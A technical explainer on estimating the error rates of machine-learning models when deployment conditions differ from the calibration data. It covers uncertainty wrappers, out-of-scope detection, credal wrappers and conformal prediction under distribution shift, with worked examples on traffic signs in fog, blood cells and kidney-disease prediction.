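*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that single reward models consistently overestimated the chance that an unfinished solution would lead to a correct answer. Several standard recalibration methods did poorly on competition problems unlike the calibration data, but the paper's own method, which fine-tunes the reward model, did better.

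Averaging reward models often leads to better answers and can reduce the overrating of the answers they select. Researchers have largely not tested whether it also makes preference probabilities accurate for optimised answers. They could do so by saving answers from several stages of optimisation, asking people to compare them with the original model's answers, and checking the ensemble's probabilities against people's choices.

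Developers could also use such comparisons for training. They can produce the missing condition whenever they like, whereas engineers who need data from fog have to wait for it. Further optimisation against the updated reward models would change the answers again, so developers would have to keep collecting comparisons. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when they are retrained this way.

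## Uncertainty wrappers that judge a model from outside

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that the answer is right. For a model in a car, a rain sensor or the car's position may be better evidence. An *uncertainty wrapper* uses such information to estimate how often a trained model is wrong in current conditions, without looking inside the model. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute.

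### Three sources of uncertainty

Kläs distinguishes three reasons why a model's answer may be wrong:

- *Model fit:* the model is imperfect and makes some errors even on good inputs.
- *Input quality:* rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes an input harder than usual.
- *Scope compliance:* the input may not belong to the intended use at all. The intended use might be all valid traffic signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016.

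Fog can belong to either of the last two, depending on whether the developers include it in the intended use. If they do, they need labelled foggy images to measure how often the model is wrong in fog. If they don't, they only need to detect it. Problems arise when developers include fog but have no foggy images, or never think of fog.

### Building a wrapper

Building an uncertainty wrapper takes five steps, which Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe for traffic signs and pedestrians in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

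1. Choose observable *factors* that may affect the error rate, and a way to measure each one. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a separate network that recognises rain in images.
2. Run the model on labelled data and record which answers are right. Then grow a *decision tree*, which splits the inputs by simple questions about the factors, such as "Is it dark?", until each final group has a fairly uniform error rate. These groups are called *leaves*.
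3. Run the model on a separate calibration set that represents the intended use, and count the errors in each leaf.
4. Give each leaf an upper bound on its error rate, at a chosen confidence level.
5. In use, measure the factors, find the matching leaf and combine its bound with the estimated probability that the input is out of scope.

The bound allows for luck in the calibration set. Suppose a leaf contains $n$ independent calibration cases and the model gets all of them right. If the true error rate were $u$, this would happen with probability $(1-u)^n$. The upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of $u$ for which this probability is only 0.1%:

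$$(1-u)^n = 0.001, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1 - 0.001^{1/n}.$$

For 200 cases this gives 3.4%. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of cases and errors.

| Cases in leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 12.9% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | about 18% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |

A wrapper is therefore underconfident by design, especially in small leaves. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) limits this by merging leaves until each has at least 200 calibration cases. The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 5%.

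Developers can read the tree and check whether its conditions make sense, but its sharp boundaries can produce odd results. Pedestrians 14.9 and 15.1 metres away may fall into different leaves with very different bounds. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing these jumps, using images from a driving simulator. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising by Brier score, but all five methods were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree.

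### Adding the chance of being out of scope

Let $u$ be the bound for the leaf and $s$ the probability that the input is out of scope. The probability of a wrong answer is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{in scope})\,(1-s) + P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{out of scope})\,s \;\le\; u\,(1-s) + s.$$

The last step assumes that every out-of-scope answer is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* already makes this worst-case assumption, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended use. If the in-scope error rate is bounded at 3.4% and the chance of being out of scope is 2%, the combined bound is 5.3%.

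*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to a component that recognises stop signs. The component may miss at most 0.2% of them, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. If it never leaves its intended scope, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test with 100,000. If it is out of scope 0.05% of the time, the bound on its miss rate from testing must be about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. By the same formula, no test result would be good enough if the component were out of scope more than 0.2% of the time.

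The probability $s$ is much harder to estimate than $u$. In the example, the developers estimate $s$ from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone usually can't provide this estimate, so it also requires expert judgement. Therefore $s$, the part of the formula that deals with missing conditions, has the weakest statistical basis.

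### A calibration set without fog

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is wrong on 40% of foggy images, and neither the training data nor the wrapper's calibration set contains any. A leaf for dry daylight has 200 images and no errors, so its bound is 3.4%. Even if the car has a fog sensor, the tree can't split on its readings, because they are the same for every image in the data. A foggy image taken on a dry day therefore falls into this leaf and gets the same bound. If the leaf had 1,000 clear images and no errors, the bound would be 0.7%, even further from the 40% error rate in fog.

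The statistics are correct, but they apply only to images drawn in the same way as those in the calibration set. Kläs states that a guarantee holds only while the model is used within its intended scope. Even then, the calibration set has to represent the whole scope, including rare conditions.

With only a few foggy images, the wrapper may not be able to separate them from clear ones. Suppose there are 30 foggy images, of which the classifier gets 12 wrong, and 970 clear images, of which it gets 10 wrong. If each leaf needs at least 200 cases, the foggy images can't have their own. Together with the clear images they form a leaf with 22 errors in 1,000 cases and an upper bound of about 4% on the error rate. This bound is valid for the same mix of clear and foggy images, but it is far too low for foggy images alone.

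The scope model can prevent this if developers know about the problem. They might exclude fog from the intended use and have the car measure visibility. When visibility is poor, $s$ is 1 and the combined bound is 100%. This overstates the error rate, since 60% of the answers are right, but it holds however fog changes the way signs look. The car can then slow down or rely on other information.

Without a visibility sensor, the scope model may have only an overall estimate that 2% of images are foggy. Every image, clear or foggy, then gets a combined bound of 5.3%. The bound is correct on average over all driving but far too low in fog. A wrapper needs to detect a missing condition when it occurs, but developers can choose sensors only for conditions they have thought of.

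### Wrappers and deep ensembles compared

In *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?*, Jöckel and Kläs (2021) compared wrappers with deep ensembles on traffic signs. The wrapper had a slightly worse Brier score but provided statistical bounds and human-readable conditions. According to Gerber and colleagues, Jöckel and Kläs also found wrappers especially useful in difficult circumstances, such as when training data are limited.

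The bounds could explain the slightly worse Brier score, because this score penalises unnecessary caution as well as overconfidence. A wrapper also gives every image in a leaf the same estimate, while an ensemble can give them different ones.

Developers can also use the ensemble's output as one of the wrapper's factors. The tree might then have a leaf for rainy images on which the members disagree, and the calibration set would show how often the ensemble is wrong there. Like recalibration, this can correct an ensemble that is generally over- or underconfident. But if the data contain no fog and the members agree on a wrong answer for a foggy image, that image still falls into a leaf where agreement has usually meant a correct answer.

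Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. Wrappers also gave the most reliable estimates for single answers there, but conformal prediction isn't designed for that task. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, where the wrapper method originated, carried out both comparisons. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, particularly if they left a known condition out of all the development data.

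### Several images of the same sign

Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to the series of images a car takes as it approaches a traffic sign. They took 1,307 series of German traffic signs and added nine artificial defects, including rain, haze, darkness and dirt on the lens. For the calibration and test images, they used German weather records and street maps to combine these defects realistically.

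The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over all images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6%, averaged over series of ten images. Groß and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the probability that the vote was wrong. The table gives the simplified Brier score, which compares only this probability with whether the vote was wrong, and the calibration loss component of that score. The first row follows from the error rate.

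| Estimate of the probability of an error | Brier score | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate for every vote | 0.0526 | 0 |
| Basic wrapper, latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 |
| Product of the wrapper's estimates so far | 0.0490 | 0.0057 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0015 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0100 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0010 |

Multiplying the estimates for successive images gave highly overconfident results because it assumes that the errors are independent. Under that assumption, three images with a 10% chance of error each have only a 0.1% chance of all being wrong. But the images share the same weather and dirty lens, so the classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Taking the highest estimate was so cautious that it scored worse than always stating the overall error rate.

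The extended wrapper adds four factors to the tree: the number of images so far, the share whose answers agree with the vote, the number of different answers the classifier has given, and the accumulated certainty of the agreeing answers. The share and the accumulated certainty alone gave the same Brier score as all four. Answers for different images can agree because they share an error, as can answers from ensemble members. The wrapper handles this better than multiplication because it estimates from the calibration set how often agreeing answers are wrong.

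For familiar defects, the wrapper gave a useful upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate in 65.9% of cases, and Groß and colleagues measured no overconfidence on the test images. However, they left out the scope model because all the images belonged to the intended use. The same nine defects occurred in the training, calibration and test data, so the study doesn't test a condition missing from the training data.

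The 99.9% confidence level is probably also too optimistic. The calibration images come from only 392 recorded series, each repeated with 28 combinations of defects. The usual formula for the bound assumes independent cases, but if the classifier has trouble with a particular sign, many of its errors will occur together.

### Blood cells from healthy donors

The same problem had visible effects in a medical study, *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). The study used data from *flow cytometry*, which identifies blood cells by how they scatter laser light and by the glow of dyes attached to them. Technicians usually sort the cells into types by drawing boundaries on plots. Four small networks learned to do this, each for one type of cell and each with its own wrapper.

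The factors included the measured intensities and how closely a cell resembled others in the same blood sample. For natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, better factors and separate trees for positive and negative answers improved the wrapper's Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. A constant estimate equal to the error rate would have scored 0.0066.

Doctors usually need the proportion of each cell type, so Jöckel and colleagues added up the estimates for single cells. For example, if a network identifies 6,000 of 10,000 cells as lymphocytes with an error bound of 1%, up to 60 of those may be wrong. If the bound for the other 4,000 cells is 2%, the network may have missed up to 80 lymphocytes. The true count should then be between 5,940 and 6,080, or 59.4% to 60.8% of all cells.

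These ranges often contained the true proportion and tended to be wider where the network had made larger errors. But in some samples they were too narrow, including one where the network had clearly failed. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because cells from the same donor are not independent. The almost 2.3 million cells in the calibration set came from only 33 donors. If one donor in 50 has an unusual feature that affects every cell in the sample, there is a 51% chance that none of the 33 calibration donors has it, however many cells are measured from each.

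Doctors use such measurements to look for immune disorders, but all 100 donors in the study were healthy. Patients with these disorders may therefore be a deployment condition that the data miss. Jöckel and colleagues did not build a scope model, but they suggest that such a model could use age, sex, unusual intensities or a general method for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting inputs that are out of scope

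A scope model based on position or weather can detect only the conditions its developers have listed. A more general approach compares new inputs with the training data. *SafeML*, which researchers at Fraunhofer IESE helped develop, collects a batch of new inputs and measures how far its distribution is from that of the training data. One of its measures, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, is

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr|,$$

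where $F(x)$ is the share of inputs for which some feature, such as brightness, is at most $x$. If 30% of training images but 80% of new images are below some level of brightness, $D$ is at least 0.5.

The original version rejected a batch when the distance exceeded a threshold. Developers had to decide how many inputs to collect and where to set the threshold, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposed a systematic way to make both choices. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), tuning the threshold is still a challenge.

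In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) convert the distance into an estimated error rate, which a wrapper could use as its scope estimate. They built calibration batches with increasing shares of misclassified images and fit a curve relating distance to error rate. For traffic signs, they calculated the distances using features from the classifier's last layer, because raw pixels separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well.

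They trained the classifier on ordinary images and fitted the curve on images distorted with fog and frost. They tested the method on fog and frost again, on frost and snow, and on two kinds of blur that were not used to train the classifier or fit the curve. Each batch had 50 images. The method rejected a batch if its estimated error rate was above 50%, and a batch counted as bad if its true error rate was above 50%. The table shows the results for the Cramér–von Mises distance, one of six distance measures.

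| Distortions in the test | Batches rejected | Wrongly rejected | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two kinds of blur | 15 | 7 | 0 |

The method missed no bad batches with the entirely new distortions, and neither did four of the other five measures. But the counts imply that each test had only about eight bad batches. Even if those batches were independent, catching all eight would be consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. About half of the rejections were wrong.

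The 50% threshold makes the task easier than it would be in many applications. If a classifier is wrong on 40% of foggy images, as in the running example, an average batch of those images wouldn't count as bad. When Farhad and colleagues lowered the threshold to 40%, many more batches counted as bad. The method missed 11% to 21% of them, depending on the measure, even though the distortions were the same fog and frost as in the calibration batches.

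Fraunhofer IESE has since demonstrated the method on images from different collections in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024). The estimated error rate was between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of familiar traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. For a model that detects people, it was at most 0.15 on familiar photographs and between 0.43 and 0.47 on street scenes from another collection. The method separated the collections in both cases, but a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted every batch of street scenes. Fraunhofer IESE doesn't compare the person detector's estimated error rates with its actual error rates, so the results don't show whether those estimates were calibrated.

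Batches also take time to collect. A car entering a fog bank would need many foggy images before the distance rose, but it may have to recognise the first road sign correctly. Averaging over a batch can hide a single unusual input.

Using the classifier's own features creates another weakness. If the classifier represents a foggy 30 the same way as a clear 80, the distance will be small even though the classifier's answer is wrong. Even a perfect measure of distance could not distinguish worlds A and B, because their foggy images look the same. Density-aware calibration, which also relies on distances between a network's features, had mixed results in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues.

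### Credal wrappers

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents another way to combine an ensemble's predictions, called a *credal wrapper*. For each class $k$, it takes the lowest probability $L_k$ and the highest probability $U_k$ that any member gives. These ranges define a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution that stays within them. Despite its name, a credal wrapper doesn't use weather sensors or a calibration set.

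To get a single prediction, they move the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the lower to the upper limit for every class:

$$p_k = L_k + \alpha\,(U_k - L_k), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1 - \sum_j L_j}{\sum_j (U_j - L_j)}.$$

This choice of $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, the result is the midpoint of the range. If four members give "30" a probability of 90% and one gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 82%, but the credal wrapper gives 70%. One outlying member therefore has more influence than in an average, and the number of members on each side doesn't matter. With more than two classes, the method can also raise confidence slightly.

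Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on distorted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. The credal wrapper had a lower ECE than plain averaging for several network designs. This is direct evidence that combining the same members differently can improve calibration under shift without labelled data from the new condition.

The ranges also helped to recognise unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues scored each image by the difference between the highest and lowest uncertainty (measured as entropy) within the credal set. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the chance that a house-number image scored higher than a familiar image was 93.8%, compared with 89.6% for the usual measure of disagreement. With ImageNet networks and a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, the improvement was only from 65.7% to 66.2%. The new score also takes more computation, especially with many classes.

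Like any weighted average, the credal wrapper's prediction stays within the range of its members' probabilities, so it can't correct an error they all share.

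## Conformal prediction when deployment differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction returns a set or interval that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, whereas an uncertainty wrapper attaches an error bound to a single answer. Conformal prediction works with any model, including an ensemble, and needs a calibration set.

### The split procedure

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. Suppose developers have 99 calibration cases and want intervals that contain the true distance to the car ahead 90% of the time.

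1. Run the model on the 99 cases and give each one an *error score*, here the difference between the estimated and the true distance, ignoring its sign.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. Say it is 2 metres.
3. For a new case, return every distance within 2 metres of the estimate. An estimate of 30 metres gives an interval from 28 to 32 metres.

For a classifier, the error score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the true class. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives an image 55% for "30", 35% for "80" and 10% for "50", the set contains "30" and "80".

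With $n$ calibration cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With fewer than nine cases and a 90% target, this rank exceeds $n$, so the prediction set must include every possible answer.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This is true if they are independent draws from the same distribution. The new case's error score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true distance whenever that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$. The guarantee does not depend on the quality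 of the model, but a poor model gets wide intervals.

### An average over conditions

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a developer's particular set can give coverage below 90%.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over conditions. Suppose 10% of images are foggy, both in the calibration set and in deployment. The intervals might contain the true distance for 95% of clear images and 45% of foggy ones, which averages 90%. In a valley where half of the images are foggy, the same intervals would contain the true distance only 70% of the time.

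No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that, if inputs vary continuously, such a method would need intervals of infinite average length. Developers can get a guarantee for each of a few broad groups by running the procedure separately on, for example, clear and foggy calibration images, which gives each group its own threshold.

Wrappers sort inputs into groups by observable conditions. Jöckel and colleagues combined them with conformal prediction and compared the resulting prediction sets with those from other methods. The combination did best on adaptivity (how well set size follows input difficulty) and on interval coverage within separate conditions. But if the calibration data contain no fog, the combination has no foggy group from which to calculate a threshold.

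Developers may know the deployment conditions but not how often each will occur. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested conformal methods on mixes of 26 domains in varying proportions. Standard conformal prediction missed its target for some mixes, while the proposed methods met it for all. A worst-case method also met it for all, but its prediction sets contained the right answer far more often than the target required, which usually means they were larger than necessary. The test used new mixes of known domains, so the results don't extend to a domain that nobody has sampled.

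### Kidney patients from another hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how far interval coverage can fall when the cases aren't exchangeable. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from 24 measurements and other facts about each patient. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, with 279 used for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. The outside data came from 97 patients at a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom counted as ill.

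The target was 90%. A set could contain "ill", "not ill", both or neither.

| Model | Interval coverage, Vellore | Interval coverage, Boston | Answers per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

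Four of the five models met the target in Vellore, but none reached 30% in Boston. The random forest and XGBoost are ensembles of decision trees, and the random forest fell the most, by 76 points.

XGBoost returned an empty set for about half of the Boston patients, which could at least warn a doctor that something is wrong. Logistic regression gave no such warning because it returned exactly one answer for every patient, and it was right for 23 of the 97. There were also 23 ill patients, so it may have classified every patient as ill.

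Disease was much rarer in Boston (24% of patients, compared with 62.5% in Vellore), but this alone can't explain the collapse in coverage. The random forest's prediction sets missed the correct diagnosis for only two of the 61 Vellore test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, the sets included the correct diagnosis for 91% of that group, so changing only the proportion of patients with disease would have left coverage at about 91% or higher.

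The inputs and labels had changed too. Seven of the 24 features were missing for every Boston patient, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The Boston patients counted as ill if a formula based on their blood creatinine put their kidney function below a cut-off. None of the models could tell ill from healthy Boston patients much better than chance.

A test on 97 patients is large enough to establish the failure. Even for naive Bayes, which did best with 24 correct sets, the 95% interval for coverage is only about 17% to 34%. The test is too small to rank the models, since the worst had 20 correct sets. It also can't show how much coverage usually falls at a new hospital. The patients come from a public demonstration sample, which Eniolade presents as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance.

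The Vellore results are uncertain as well. Eniolade attributes logistic regression's 80.3% coverage to its poorly calibrated probabilities, but the coverage guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. With 60 calibration cases and 61 test cases, a single model would have coverage this low by chance about 6% of the time, and testing five models made at least one such result more likely.

### Weighting the calibration cases

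If developers know which inputs are more common in deployment, they can give similar calibration cases more weight. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common an input like $x$ is in deployment than in the calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues give calibration case $i$ and the new case these shares:

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

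The threshold is the smallest error score at which the combined share of all scores up to and including it reaches 90%. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. If the new case's share, $p_{\text{new}}$, is above 10%, the other shares total less than 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every possible answer.

The guarantee holds only if the relation between input and label stays the same and every kind of input met in deployment has some chance of appearing in the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups, which here can be clear and foggy images. Suppose there are 100 calibration images and half of the images in deployment are foggy.

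| Foggy calibration images | Weight of a foggy image relative to a clear one | Share of a new foggy image | Set for a new foggy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.8% | Limited |
| 5 | 19 | 9.1% | Limited |
| 4 | 24 | 11.1% | Every possible answer |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% | Every possible answer |

If the calibration data contain no foggy images, the method returns a set with every possible answer for a foggy image, which is in effect no answer. This at least shows that the calibration data do not help with that image. The method can still return useful sets for clear images.

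Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure of its *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the first row of the table, the 100 images are worth only 36 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% coverage target. Without shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Every shifted test case came from the original data, so the test and calibration inputs were guaranteed to overlap.

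To estimate the weights, one trains a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs and uses its odds, much as Cai and colleagues did to find the inputs that two places share. This is easier with five input variables, as in the noise data, than with photographs. To avoid infinite weights, Tibshirani and colleagues capped one classifier's probabilities at 99%, which limits the odds to 99. If there were 2,000 clear calibration images and 2,000 deployment images, half of them foggy, a new foggy image would then have only 9% of the total weight, and the method would return a limited set even though no calibration image was foggy.

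Even perfect weights can't distinguish worlds A and B, because their blurred signs look the same. *Pseudo-calibration*, which uses the model's own answers as labels for unlabelled deployment images, can't distinguish them either. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive lower limits on coverage that depend on the classifier's loss on familiar data and on how far the images of each class have shifted. Their method makes the labels partly random where the classifier is uncertain. On digits and small photographs, it reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. If a classifier is confidently wrong in fog, however, the labels it produces will contain the same errors.

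### A limit on how much can change

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't try to estimate the shift. They ask how much interval coverage can be lost if the shift is small. They measure it by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If all cases are independent and calibration case $i$ has weight $w_i$ and distance $d_i$ from the new case, then

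$$\text{loss of interval coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i - d_i^2)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

With 99 equally weighted cases, each at a distance of 0.02, the loss in coverage is at most about 4 points, so a 90% target still guarantees 86% coverage. If foggy images look nothing like clear ones, the distance is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

The bound also holds if one compares only the distributions of the error scores, which often differ less than the input distributions do. In the earlier distance example, errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear weather and 3 metres in fog. Intervals calibrated in clear weather would contain the true distance about 42% of the time in fog. The distance between the two distributions of error scores is about 0.48, so the bound guarantees only 17% coverage. This guarantee is of little use, and calculating it requires knowing how large the errors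 in fog are.

The weights must not depend on the data, so developers have to decide in advance which cases are likely to resemble the new one. If conditions change gradually, they can give recent cases more weight. If each step back multiplies the weight by 0.99, a case from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a current one. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of a weighted version stayed close to it.

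Unlike weights estimated from the inputs, fixed weights keep the full guarantee if nothing has changed. They also don't require the relation between input and label to stay the same. But they help little when a car suddenly enters fog, because even its most recent calibration cases come from clear weather.

### Adjusting after each outcome

If the right answer becomes known soon after each prediction, developers can correct the intervals as they go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ by a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after every case:

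$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which tends to widen the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

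The working value can't drift far outside the range 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval includes everything and never misses, which pushes the value back up, and above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, which pushes it back down. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average error rate is within 9.1 points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000, whatever happens to the data.

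This result is strong because it covers conditions that nobody has sampled, but it concerns only the long-run average. Intervals that contain the true value for all of 900 clear images and miss it for all of 100 foggy ones also have an error rate of 10%. With 99 calibration cases, a car entering fog could have its intervals miss eleven times in a row before they widened to include every possible distance. The car would also need to learn the true distance after each estimate, whereas electricity forecasters routinely receive their true values.

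*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds results about shorter periods. The 2021 paper required a known shift size, a particular statistical model of how the data change, and a prediction model that stays fixed over time. The later method requires none of these and adapts when the size of the shift changes.

### Prediction intervals beyond the training range

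*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods, including conformal methods and a deep ensemble, on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. Under *soft* shift, the deployment data contained more of one kind of input but still overlapped with the training data. Under *hard* shift, five datasets required predictions beyond the training range, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger samples. The other two involved a new fault in jet engines and an air-quality sensor in its first winter.

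The table shows interval coverage for five of the methods, averaged over the datasets. The target coverage is 95%. Interval width is given as a share of the quantity's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, boosted trees that predict a range | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
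| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal, boosted trees that predict a range | 96% | 95% | 88% where it answered | 0.36 |

Under hard shift, two of the conformal methods did worse than the deep ensemble, which has no coverage guarantee. Both methods use trees, which can't continue a trend beyond the training data. When the training data stopped at 25% glazing, the trees that predict a range gave an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing. The observed average was 25.4, and the deep ensemble, which continued the trend, predicted 24.5. Calibration had widened the conformal intervals by an amount suited to buildings like those in the calibration data, and they contained the true value only 4% of the time.

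The Gaussian process did better because its intervals widen as inputs get farther from the data. How fast they widen depends on its *kernel*, the function that determines how similar two inputs are. Choosing the kernel on familiar data raised the conformal version's interval coverage from 25% to 72% on the buildings but lowered it from 100% to 54% on ship turbines. Nothing in the familiar data indicated whether coverage would rise or fall.

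Weighted conformal prediction behaved much as the fog example suggests. On the five datasets beyond the training range, it gave no usable interval for 98% of cases on average. It gave usable intervals for 3% of the old concrete samples, about eight in each run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. With the new engine fault, it gave usable intervals more often, and they contained the true value 97% of the time. That coverage was luck, because the guarantee didn't apply: the sensor readings overlapped with familiar ones, but their relation to the engine's remaining life had changed.

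Small calibration sets also led the method to give no answer under soft shift. It gave no answer for 54% of the buildings, where the effective sample size was 12. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the true weights, it gave no answer slightly more often with those weights (28% of cases) than with estimated ones (26%).

The coverage guarantee can fail even without shift if the cases are related. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated the split method on measurements from engines the model had already trained on, its interval coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. The blood-cell study had a similar problem because its many cells came from few donors.

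### Conformal prediction around an ensemble

Developers can also build conformal intervals around a deep ensemble. They divide each calibration error by the spread of the members' predictions and use the ratios as scores. If the threshold is 2, each interval extends two spreads either side of the ensemble's mean. This corrects a spread that is generally too small, and the interval still widens where the members disagree more. For time series, *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes EnbPI, a method for ensembles that keeps recalibrating on a fixed-length window of recent data.

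The ensemble that Lawal and colleagues tested looks like a good candidate for conformal prediction. Under hard shift, its intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger (median correlation 0.65), but they were still too narrow. The researchers suggest that scaling up the intervals using labelled data from the new condition could restore coverage, but they didn't test whether a scaling factor fitted on familiar data would do so.

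As with JUCAL, it would work only if a given amount of disagreement corresponded to the same size of error in the new condition as in the calibration data. If the ensemble members share a mistake in fog, a conformal interval around their predictions will be narrow and in the wrong place.
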